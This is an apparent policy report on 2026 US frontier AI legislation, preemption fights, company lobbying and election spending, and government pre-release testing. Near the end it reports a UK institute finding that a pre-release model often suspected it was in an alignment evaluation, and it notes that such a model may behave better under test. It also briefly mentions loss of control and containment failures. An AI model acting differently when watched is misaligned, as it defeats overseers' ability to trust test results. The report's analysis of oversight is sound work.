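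A law based on existing practice can also fail to cover new kinds of incident, just as California's disclosure rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. The Next Web reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. OpenAI deserves some credit for asking California to close a gap that had left it with no legal duty to report.

### Audits without auditors

NetChoice mainly objected that nobody could comply with SB 315. Bos wrote that the law required audits under "generally accepted auditing standards" when no such standards existed for frontier AI safety, so companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors" or risk fines of up to $3 million. The objection is partly right, because no profession of frontier AI auditors exists yet and an audit is of little use if each auditor decides what compliance means.

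Illinois requires only a compliance audit, which is easier than judging whether a model is safe. For example, a company might commit in its framework to completing a biological-weapons test before every major release. The auditor can ask for the test records and compare their dates with the release dates, without knowing how to build a better test.

Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, expects companies to use the large accounting firms or smaller research organizations such as METR as auditors. The NYU center also points out that the audit duty does not begin until 2028, and expects the law to create demand for auditors and standards. Bos accepts that qualified auditors could eventually appear but says the law gives them no path. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 are attempts to provide one, so OpenAI's support for them is more useful to Illinois than another general endorsement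 of audits would be.

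## Positions on federal bills and on overriding state law

OpenAI was asking the federal government to override state AI laws six months before California enacted the first of the three frontier laws. By the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic accepted some preemption in return for a federal law, but they disagreed about how strong that law had to be. In October, a leaked bill cast doubt on whether Anthropic would insist on the terms it had published.

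### OpenAI's 2025 request and the attempts to bar state laws

In March 2025 the Trump administration was collecting ideas for an AI Action Plan. *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) reports that OpenAI wanted the federal government to preempt state AI bills and instead offer companies a voluntary partnership that would not set rules. Companies that joined would get a single "front door" to federal experts and an easier route to government contracts. OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued that China would benefit if American companies had to comply with "overly burdensome state laws".

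Meyer thought the industry had good reason to fear overlapping laws, since states had 741 AI bills pending. But OpenAI offered very little in exchange for overriding state laws. Under its proposal, a company could have avoided state regulation and won federal contracts without accepting any enforceable duty. OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint offered the public much more, including mandatory evaluations and annual audits.

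Congress tried twice in 2025 to restrict state AI laws. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove a ten-year moratorium from the "One Big Beautiful Bill Act". A later attempt to attach preemption to the annual defense bill also failed.

Amodei had argued against the ten-year freeze in June 2025. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he suggested that states adopt narrow disclosure rules, which a national standard would replace once Congress enacted one. So even then, Anthropic did not oppose preemption in principle. OpenAI's March request pointed toward wider preemption, but that does not mean OpenAI endorsed a ten-year freeze.

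In November 2025, Trump demanded "one Federal Standard", as quoted in Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). A month later, he issued the executive order on state AI laws. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a legislative framework urging Congress to adopt a federal rulebook. Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) notes that the framework changed no law and advises companies to prepare for overlapping state and federal rules.

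xAI went to court. On April 9, 2026, it sued to block the Colorado AI Act, a law against discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department joined the case against the state two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days after that, the court blocked enforcement completely. Jung counts this as the first win for the department's task force on state AI laws.

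A lawsuit is firmer evidence of a company's position than a policy paper, because the company has to pay for it and file it under its own name. xAI's lawsuit shows that the company would fight a state law it disliked. It doesn't show whether xAI wants Congress to override state frontier AI laws, which cover catastrophic risks. Musk had supported one such bill, California's SB 1047.

### Preemption terms in the June 2026 papers

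OpenAI's June blueprint calls for overriding state laws that address the same frontier risks once its proposed federal framework is in place. Anthropic set a stricter condition in its own framework, under which Congress should leave state law alone unless it enacts a regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework".

Even then, Anthropic would let Congress override state law only on the functions Congress takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risks, licensing evaluators and closely related reporting. Courts would resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states. People could still sue under state law, and a developer could not use compliance with the federal rules as a defense. For example, if a model helped someone cause a disaster, the victims could argue that its safeguards were negligent even if the developer had passed every federal evaluation.

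If Congress copied the Illinois law, the federal law would require a safety framework, incident reports and an annual compliance audit from every large developer. This would come close to the last step of OpenAI's reverse federalism. Under Anthropic's terms, the federal law could not override any state law, because it would include no independent technical evaluation and no way to block a dangerous model.

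A weakness of Anthropic's condition is that its enforcement measures are optional, so a legislator could pick the lightest ones and still claim to have met the condition.

Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, noted that Anthropic took this position even though Trump wanted Congress to supersede state rules and the company would need his support for its policy goals. The government had also put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A different position on preemption would probably have pleased the administration more.

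### The Great American AI Act draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026, two days after OpenAI's blueprint. The 269-page text would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and the ban would have expired after three years.

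Under the draft, a state could have restricted how a company offers chatbots to children, but could not have required the developer to publish a summary of its training data, as California's AB 2013 does. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could also override the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office instead said the bill would "federalize" them.

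The draft federal replacement would have required developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports on terms that, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, closely tracked state law. The main addition was that organizations licensed by CAISI would audit developers with more than $500 million in revenue twice a year. The draft would also have given CAISI a permanent legal basis, as OpenAI wanted.

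Labor unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft also drew industry criticism, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements.

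### The original FRONTIER Act

On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers models above the 10^26 FLOP threshold that the states use, and sorts their developers by size. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the duties:

- **Every frontier developer** publishes a transparency report with each new model and reports critical safety incidents.
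- **Large developers**, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, also publish a safety framework and hire a compliance auditor every year.
- **Very large developers**, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending, also hire a licensed evaluator to assess their risks continuously.

The two companies in the earlier example would both be exempt from this bill, because their model used only 3×10^25 FLOPs. If the smaller one, which spends $600 million a year on research, trained a successor with 2×10^26 FLOPs, it would have to publish a framework and pay for audits once its total spending passed $1 billion, in its second year. Anthropic's June thresholds would still exempt it. The bill would not require a licensed evaluator until the company had spent $10 billion, so a dangerous model from a mid-sized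 developer might get only a check of its paperwork.

The thresholds could also become too high if dangerous models become cheaper to train. Trahan's summary says the new Commerce official in charge could raise them, but does not mention lowering them.

The licensed evaluator would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a strange test for a safety evaluator, because a very useful model could pass despite a substantial chance of disaster, and the evaluator would have to estimate the model's commercial and social value as well as its dangers.

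If the evaluator found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use, even if the company had never released it. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would have to justify the order there, and the developer could then appeal to a federal court.

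The bill also handles incidents better than the state laws do. Theft of model weights and loss of control would count as incidents even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, adds that the sponsors cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours and created a public registry of the larger developers.

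In return, states would lose the power to impose new duties on AI developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and evaluations, and incident reporting. Trahan's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets and gives no expiry date. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal law, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. A violation lasting 30 days could bring fines of up to $30 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a single violation in California.

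### OpenAI's support for audits and the Senate talks

CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported on September 15 that Lehane had met with lawmakers and endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, including its audit requirement. CBS News called this the first time OpenAI had backed a federal mandate for third-party assessments. The June blueprint had already proposed one, so the new step was endorsing it in a bill.

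A company can support parts of a bill and oppose the rest. The emergency orders conflict with OpenAI's blueprint, which gives the developer the final decision on a release. But the preemption clause would have given OpenAI much of what it wanted from the states. It would apparently have overridden the Massachusetts proposal for evaluations every 120 days, which OpenAI had opposed a month earlier.

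The companies were further apart in the Senate. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported on September 14 that OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Commerce Committee. Anthropic was skeptical, as were Democrats and AI safety groups, who said the talks risked letting the industry police itself. Two days earlier, Altman had publicly backed Amodei's call for slower development, but their agreement about the danger did not extend to legislation.

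Twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders on September 16, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signers, who included Encode AI, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, demanded that government set binding safety standards, that independent evaluators examine models before companies deploy them internally or externally, and that federal law be a minimum that states can exceed.

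Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's June paper met all three of the letter's conditions. Both companies wanted mandatory outside evaluation but accepted some preemption of state law, and Anthropic relied on evaluators' judgment where the letter asked for government standards. The letter's signers had more reason than the companies to worry about a bad deal, because a state law is hard to restore once Congress overrides it.

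*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework".

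That was only partly true. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) describe terms weaker than the June framework in several important places.

| | June framework | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' qualifications | Published standards, and possibly licensing and ratings | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
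| Evaluators' pay | Government or pooled funding to keep them independent | The developer may pay, if payment does not depend on the result |
| Grounds for blocking | Any of four violations, including a written finding of significant catastrophic risk | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Who decides | An agency, or a court if legislators prefer | A federal court, without deference to Commerce or the evaluator |
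| State law | Overridden narrowly, and only by a federal law as strong as the framework | Overridden on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

The biggest change was in what the government would have to prove. The draft would require the evaluator to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but Commerce would then have to make its own detailed case to a judge.

If an evaluator found that a model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, the framework would let the agency act on that finding once the model was in use. Under the draft, the developer's lawyers could argue that no risk was imminent because nobody knew of a terrorist planning to use the model. A judge might reject that argument, but the case could take time. The FRONTIER Act also uses "imminent", but defines it to include a catastrophic risk that is already present, which makes the argument harder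 to win.

The draft also required the court to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Calvin, of Encode AI, objected that the draft did not mention the harm from leaving a dangerous model in use. He said it made him "viscerally angry". He also said it would probably make stopping a model harder than it is under existing law, partly because it would prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risk.

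Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected that, without licensing, evaluators would compete by offering the easiest audits at the lowest price. Anthropic had warned about this "evaluator shopping" in June. Hashim added that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so any improvement would need another act of Congress.

The preemption clause was especially inconsistent with Anthropic's record. In August the company had supported the Massachusetts proposal for regular independent evaluations. The draft would have overridden state laws on outside evaluation, so it would apparently have cancelled the Massachusetts requirement soon after it passed.

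Hashim did think the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including good provisions on company security and ways to deal with containment failures and automated AI research. He also thought it was the work of a company trying to protect itself from a capricious government. Anthropic had some reason to do so, after the blacklisting and the June order that led it to switch off two models. But protection from arbitrary orders doesn't require a one-sided list of harms. The FRONTIER Act restrains the government with time limits, hearings and appeals, and still lets it act first in an emergency.

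### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces his statement at length. Cimino said congressional offices had wanted to see the framework written as a bill. He also said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, such as the ideas in Amodei's September essay on pacing, which were too new to have been put into legislative language.

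He promised to rewrite the preemption wording, which he called "not precise enough", to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. He also said the draft preserved state liability law, so victims could still have sued for damages, although a state court could not have suspended the model.

Cimino was less specific about blocking. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with workplace and chemical hazards, but he also wanted to guard against abuse of a substantial power. He agreed that the standard of proof must not be so high that the government could never use the power. He said it was probably time to reconsider the damage thresholds, which came from California law.

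Mowshowitz thought this missed the main problem. A court can weigh costs and benefits after an ordinary workplace accident, but some AI disasters would be permanent. He therefore wants officials to be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterward. He noted that even workplace safety law lets officials get a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He also worried that an evaluator chosen by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

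Amodei gave a different account on December 7. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, he said he had not read the draft. He said his team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document, and that the draft's preemption language was too broad. He also said that Anthropic's position had not changed and that he would personally join its lobbying in the coming months.

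### What a negotiating draft can show

The draft was written for negotiation, so it shows terms that the people who circulated it were prepared to see in law, including a standard of proof that Anthropic's framework had left open. It is not evidence that the company would oppose a stronger bill or that its chief executive approved every clause.

Mowshowitz took the draft as a bad sign because companies normally open a negotiation by asking for more than they expect to get, so later bargaining would probably weaken it. An innocent explanation is that Anthropic wrote a bill it thought Congress might pass. Cimino said some members were reluctant to support any bill that did not limit regulation at the state or federal level. That could explain the preemption clause, but it does not explain well why the draft lets evaluators certify themselves, when a bipartisan bill already proposed licensing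 them.

Anthropic's retraction is also hard to interpret. The company first defended the draft as "sensible policies", and disowned the preemption wording only after the public had seen it. The wording may have been a drafting mistake that the leak exposed, or a deliberate position that Anthropic dropped because of criticism. Revised text would help to settle this, especially if it restored the framework's condition that federal law be at least as strong as the state laws it replaces.

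### The bills of December 2026

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious frontier AI proposals by early December. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act, and three House members had released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three proposals would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

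| | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Obernolte, Trahan and four others | Trahan | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who evaluates | Licensed private organizations | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Power over models | Temporary emergency orders | Can block dangerous models | Must approve each advanced model before release | Can block models before release; sets safety standards |
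| Stronger state laws | Overridden in three areas | Kept | Kept | Kept |

The most striking change is on state law. In July a bipartisan group had treated preemption as part of the deal, but five months later none of the three leading proposals would override stronger state laws. Trahan may have lost Republican support as a result, since Obernolte had not joined her revised bill, though the two were still talking.

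The MONITOR Act conflicts most directly with OpenAI's June blueprint. It also goes further than Anthropic's framework, because it would require developers to get permission for every advanced model, even if no one had found a problem.

The SAFE AI Act draft is closer to what the companies' leaders said in the autumn that they wanted. It would put evaluators inside the companies, as Amodei had proposed, although they would work for the government. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. These powers resemble Amodei's speed limit and the capability limits Altman and Brockman suggested. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

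The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would not start for 18 months. That is longer than the 6-to-12-month timeframe Amodei gave in September when he warned about misbehaving agents.

A search up to early December found no company endorsement of the MONITOR Act or the SAFE AI Act draft, and no statement on any of these federal bills from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI or Amazon. By then, support for outside audits alone had become less informative, because the White House's AI task force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Support for the SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth would be much stronger evidence, since a company would be backing a law that could stop its own next model.

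## Lobbying and election spending

Google, Meta and Microsoft have taken no public position on the main federal AI bills, but each spends millions of dollars a quarter lobbying Washington. OpenAI and Anthropic spend less on lobbying, but their spending is rising quickly. AI-focused political committees spent far more, $79 million, on the 2026 congressional elections, with poor results in most of the contested races.

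### What lobbying reports reveal

A company that lobbies the federal government must file a quarterly report. The report gives the total spent, the names of the lobbyists, the parts of government they contacted, and the issues and bills they discussed. It doesn't divide the total among the bills or show which side the company took, so OpenAI and Anthropic could have filed identical entries on the Senate talks that divided them in September.

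Federal reports also leave out lobbying in the states. CalMatters, a news organization, estimated that technology companies spent about $40 million on lobbying in California in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy*.

The figures below for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a *Financial Times* article. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) gives Meta's total, and *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) compares Anthropic with Nvidia. A search up to early December 2026 found no full-year 2025 totals by company, so the last column relies on reported growth.

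| Company | Federal lobbying in 2026 | Compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $2.22 million, January to June | Nearly doubled, from a little over $1.1 million |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million, January to June | Nearly tripled, from about $1.2 million |
| Google | About $6.5 million, January to June | About the same as in earlier years |
| Microsoft | About $5 million, January to June | About the same as in earlier years |
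| Meta | $5.9 million, July to September | None found |
| Nvidia | Less than Anthropic, April to June | None found |
| Amazon | No separate figure found | None found |

Google spent almost twice as much as Anthropic, but it also lobbies on advertising, competition and many other issues, and its report doesn't show how much of the total concerned AI. Nearly all of Anthropic's business is AI. Lobbyists and policy experts attributed the growth in the AI companies' lobbying to more political fights and a more permanent presence in Washington.

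The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calculated in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying from July to September, 23 percent more than in the previous quarter and 61 percent more than a year earlier. The group counted about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

POGO's and Stan's figures don't fit together well. POGO's growth rate implies that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in total in the second quarter. Stan counts $3.17 million for OpenAI and Anthropic, which would leave about $2.9 million for Nvidia, but Anthropic alone supposedly spent more than Nvidia. The two counts probably use different methods.

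Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Anthropic's published position contradicts this, but the disclosure reports don't show whether its lobbyists follow that position.

### The committees and their donors

A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, provided it doesn't coordinate with their campaigns. It has to disclose its donors. Some nonprofits also do political work and generally don't have to name theirs.

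Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors.

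The donor lists may not show where all of the network's money went. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), The Intercept found that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

Public First Action is a nonprofit tied to two super PACs, one for each party. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) lists its priorities, including more public information about AI companies, export controls on AI chips, and no preemption of state law without a strong federal standard. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. At the end of June, Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported that Anthropic had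 supplied only $20 million of the $80 million the group said it had raised.

Politico reported in May that super PACs backed by Meta and Google had spent $10.7 million in ten California legislative races. That figure doesn't separate the two companies' shares, and a search up to early December found no account of how the PACs' candidates did.

News reports often describe Leading the Future as OpenAI's committee, but the large gifts they name came from individuals.

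| Donor | Whose money | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Company | $40 million | Public First Action |
| Meta and Google | Company-backed committees | $10.7 million spent by May 2026 | California legislative races |
| Greg Brockman | Personal | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Personal (investors) | $25 million each | Leading the Future |
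| Dario Amodei and five Anthropic employees | Personal | Over $2.2 million, including $1 million from Amodei | Public First |
| Elon Musk | Personal | At least $276 million since July | Republican midterm campaigns |

The figure for Amodei and his colleagues comes from InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report. Shultz's *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (2026) gives Musk's total and reports that Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, has also begun giving to Republican causes. Musk's donations are much larger than everyone else's here, but he gave them to a party with many other policies, so they are weak evidence of xAI's position on AI law.

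Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits. It names OpenAI among the developers, but the total includes both company and personal money.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, sought the Democratic nomination for a House seat in New York City. By Stan's count, Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, while Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million opposing him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June, finishing second.

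Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, or 42 percent of what the two networks spent on primaries. Bloomberg's total for both sides was more than $29 million, perhaps because it included other groups.

Bores lost after Leading the Future spent money to defeat him, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so New York didn't replace an advocate of regulation with an opponent. Public First's larger budget didn't save its candidate. Leading the Future may have hoped mainly to frighten other legislators, and it is hard to tell whether it succeeded, because a legislator who quietly drops a bill leaves little evidence. Bot Mutiny quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

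After the primary the networks became more cautious. In late October Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of the consumer group Public Citizen told him that the companies had underestimated public anger over data centers and AI that might automate people's jobs. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million.

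### The November results

Stan reports that most Republicans backed by either side of the AI industry lost in the closest races. The sums for the other races below come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

| Race | AI committee spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's committees: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
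| North Carolina, District 1 | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary | Buckhout lost in November |
| Colorado, District 8 | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, District 2 | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost in November |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

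White puts the AI money supporting Graham at nearly $4.1 million, somewhat less than Stan's figure. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, had called her "Data Center Darline".

These results don't show that AI money hurts candidates, because Graham and Buckhout might have lost anyway. Democrats also won Senate seats in states such as Texas, where *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) lists large crypto spending but none from AI groups. A committee's overall win rate is an equally unreliable measure of its influence. White describes how crypto committees spread small amounts among candidates who were already certain to win, which rewards allies and makes the committees look powerful. Leading the Future's preference for safe seats would have raised its win rate in the same way.

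### Spending compared with public positions

OpenAI has the most obvious conflict. It supports the RAISE Act, but its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a network that spent millions to keep one of the law's authors out of Congress. Brockman used his own money, so this is weaker evidence of company policy than a corporate donation. But he runs the company with Altman, and the network's main goal, a national standard that overrides state law, is close to what OpenAI has asked Congress for.

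Brockman has since told staff that he doesn't plan to give Leading the Future a second $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as calling the matter "so much of a distraction". Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, which Charles (2026) also reported in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*. As quoted, both men address the spending's usefulness but don't explain why someone who supports the RAISE Act would pay to defeat its author.

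Anthropic's donations match its stated policies more closely. In its February announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards and that there were few organized efforts on the other side. It denied acting in its own interest, arguing that effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. In July, Anthropic (2026) tied its second donation to the policies in its June framework.

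The July announcement also specified that neither donation could be used to influence any candidate's election. The title of Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) had described the first gift as money for candidates. The restriction keeps Anthropic's own money out of campaigns, but the donations could still increase election spending indirectly. Suppose a group has $30 million from other donors and wants to spend $20 million of it on public education. If Anthropic pays for the education, the group can spend the whole $30 million on elections, as long as the other donors allow it.

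Meta and Google are harder to assess because they have published so little to compare their spending with. At the White House, Zuckerberg endorsed voluntary audits. That position is consistent with paying to elect California legislators who oppose mandatory audits, but also with supporting candidates for reasons unrelated to frontier AI, such as rules on social media or data centers. A search up to early December found no explanation from either company that makes clear why it spent the money.

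### Whether the laws follow industry practice

Critics of the industry think companies have won laws that require little more than what the companies already do. Gizmodo concluded that without federal rules, "these companies are now dictating their own rules."

CSIS compared state bills and found, consistent with this complaint, that the strictest proposals failed and the more modest ones, which mirrored industry practice, became law. None of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan kept SB 1047's shutdown requirement. An early version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing high-risk models and protected whistleblowers, but legislators removed both provisions. CSIS thinks measures such as the release ban were probably dropped because of industry opposition and concern that they were too prescriptive.

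CSIS examined only six state bills. Three became law, two were still pending and Newsom vetoed one, SB 1047. The finding therefore depends heavily on that bill and on clauses removed from the others. Illinois is a partial exception because its law kept mandatory audits despite opposition from trade associations. By then, however, OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it.

There is direct evidence that lobbying affected some of these outcomes. Politico reported that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly at the urging of OpenAI's lobbyists. Election spending is a less likely cause. Leading the Future didn't exist when Newsom vetoed that bill, and it was about a month old when he signed SB 53. It could have influenced the final rewrite of the RAISE Act in March 2026, but two months later Illinois legislators passed the strictest of the three laws during the most expensive AI primary season so far.

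Campaign Legal Center argues that money can have influence earlier in the process, by determining who can mount a serious campaign and which proposals officeholders are willing to support. It compares the AI donors to the crypto industry, which built a large fund to punish opponents and reward allies in both parties. That strategy depends on legislators believing the fund can defeat them, and the 2026 results gave them less reason to believe it.

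Lobbying is only one possible explanation for the pattern. CSIS emphasizes that the same fairly small group of people worked on many of the rules. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then led a working group on the European code of practice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford helped write both the California expert report that preceded SB 53 and the European code. State legislators coordinated with one another, and many of the same advocacy groups took part in several places. These people could have reached similar conclusions without any company persuading them.

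Once California had enacted SB 53, other states also had a tested text to copy. CSIS calls this a possible "lock-in effect" and notes that New York and Massachusetts moved quickly toward the California model. Even without lobbying, a legislator might copy the law to avoid a veto or a long argument over definitions. Such copying would also make a company's early influence in California much more valuable, so this explanation and the lobbying one can both be true.

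The strictest proposals may also have been unpopular on their merits. Experts told CSIS that even committed European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time, and the negotiators of the EU's AI Act never considered a mandatory shutdown power. Europe had its own industry lobbying, but its legislators were generally more willing than American legislators to regulate technology companies heavily.

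"Industry practice" is partly a product of government pressure. Leading AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, and the compute threshold in the state laws comes from Biden's 2023 executive order. Some companies also fall well short of the practices they describe. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, in which only three of seven firms reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

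## How the companies test, comply and decide on releases

Five of the seven companies let the US government test their models before release, although no law requires it. OpenAI has held back a model that failed the company's alignment tests, and Anthropic gave an outside evaluator enough access to write an unflattering review. In other cases the companies dropped a promise or limited what outsiders could examine.

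Companies' motives for accepting tests are harder to establish. A company may accept tests because it believes in them, because its competitors accept them, or because it hopes to persuade legislators that a stricter rule is unnecessary.

### Testing agreements with governments

CAISI has agreements both with companies that want mandatory tests and with companies that have taken no public position on them.

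| Company | CAISI agreement | Public position on mandatory testing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Since August 2024 | Wants independent evaluation and a power to block |
| OpenAI | Since August 2024 | Wants CAISI evaluations, with the developer deciding on release |
| Google DeepMind | Since May 2026 | Wants models to have to pass, once the tests work |
| Microsoft | Since May 2026 | None found |
| xAI | Since May 2026 | None found |
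| Meta | None found | None found |
| Amazon | None found | None found |

Under these agreements, CAISI can test a model before and after its release. NIST says developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, so evaluators can find out what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. Staff from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. Any changes a developer makes in response to the tests are voluntary.

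By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. NIST's announcement gives that number but no results, so outsiders can't tell from it how many models did badly or whether any developer changed a model afterward.

Anthropic says it also submits models before release to the UK AI Security Institute, Britain's counterpart to CAISI. The institute, which publishes some of its findings, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This is a problem for any law that relies on test results, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than in ordinary use.

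The May agreements came a day after reports that the Trump administration was considering pre-release clearance for new models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The companies must have negotiated for longer than a day, but they may have known what the White House was considering. Joining a voluntary program was also an easy way to argue against a mandatory one. The agreements are therefore weak evidence that Microsoft or xAI would accept a test that could stop a release. Google DeepMind's agreement is easier to take at face value, because Hassabis publicly asked for mandatory tests two months later.

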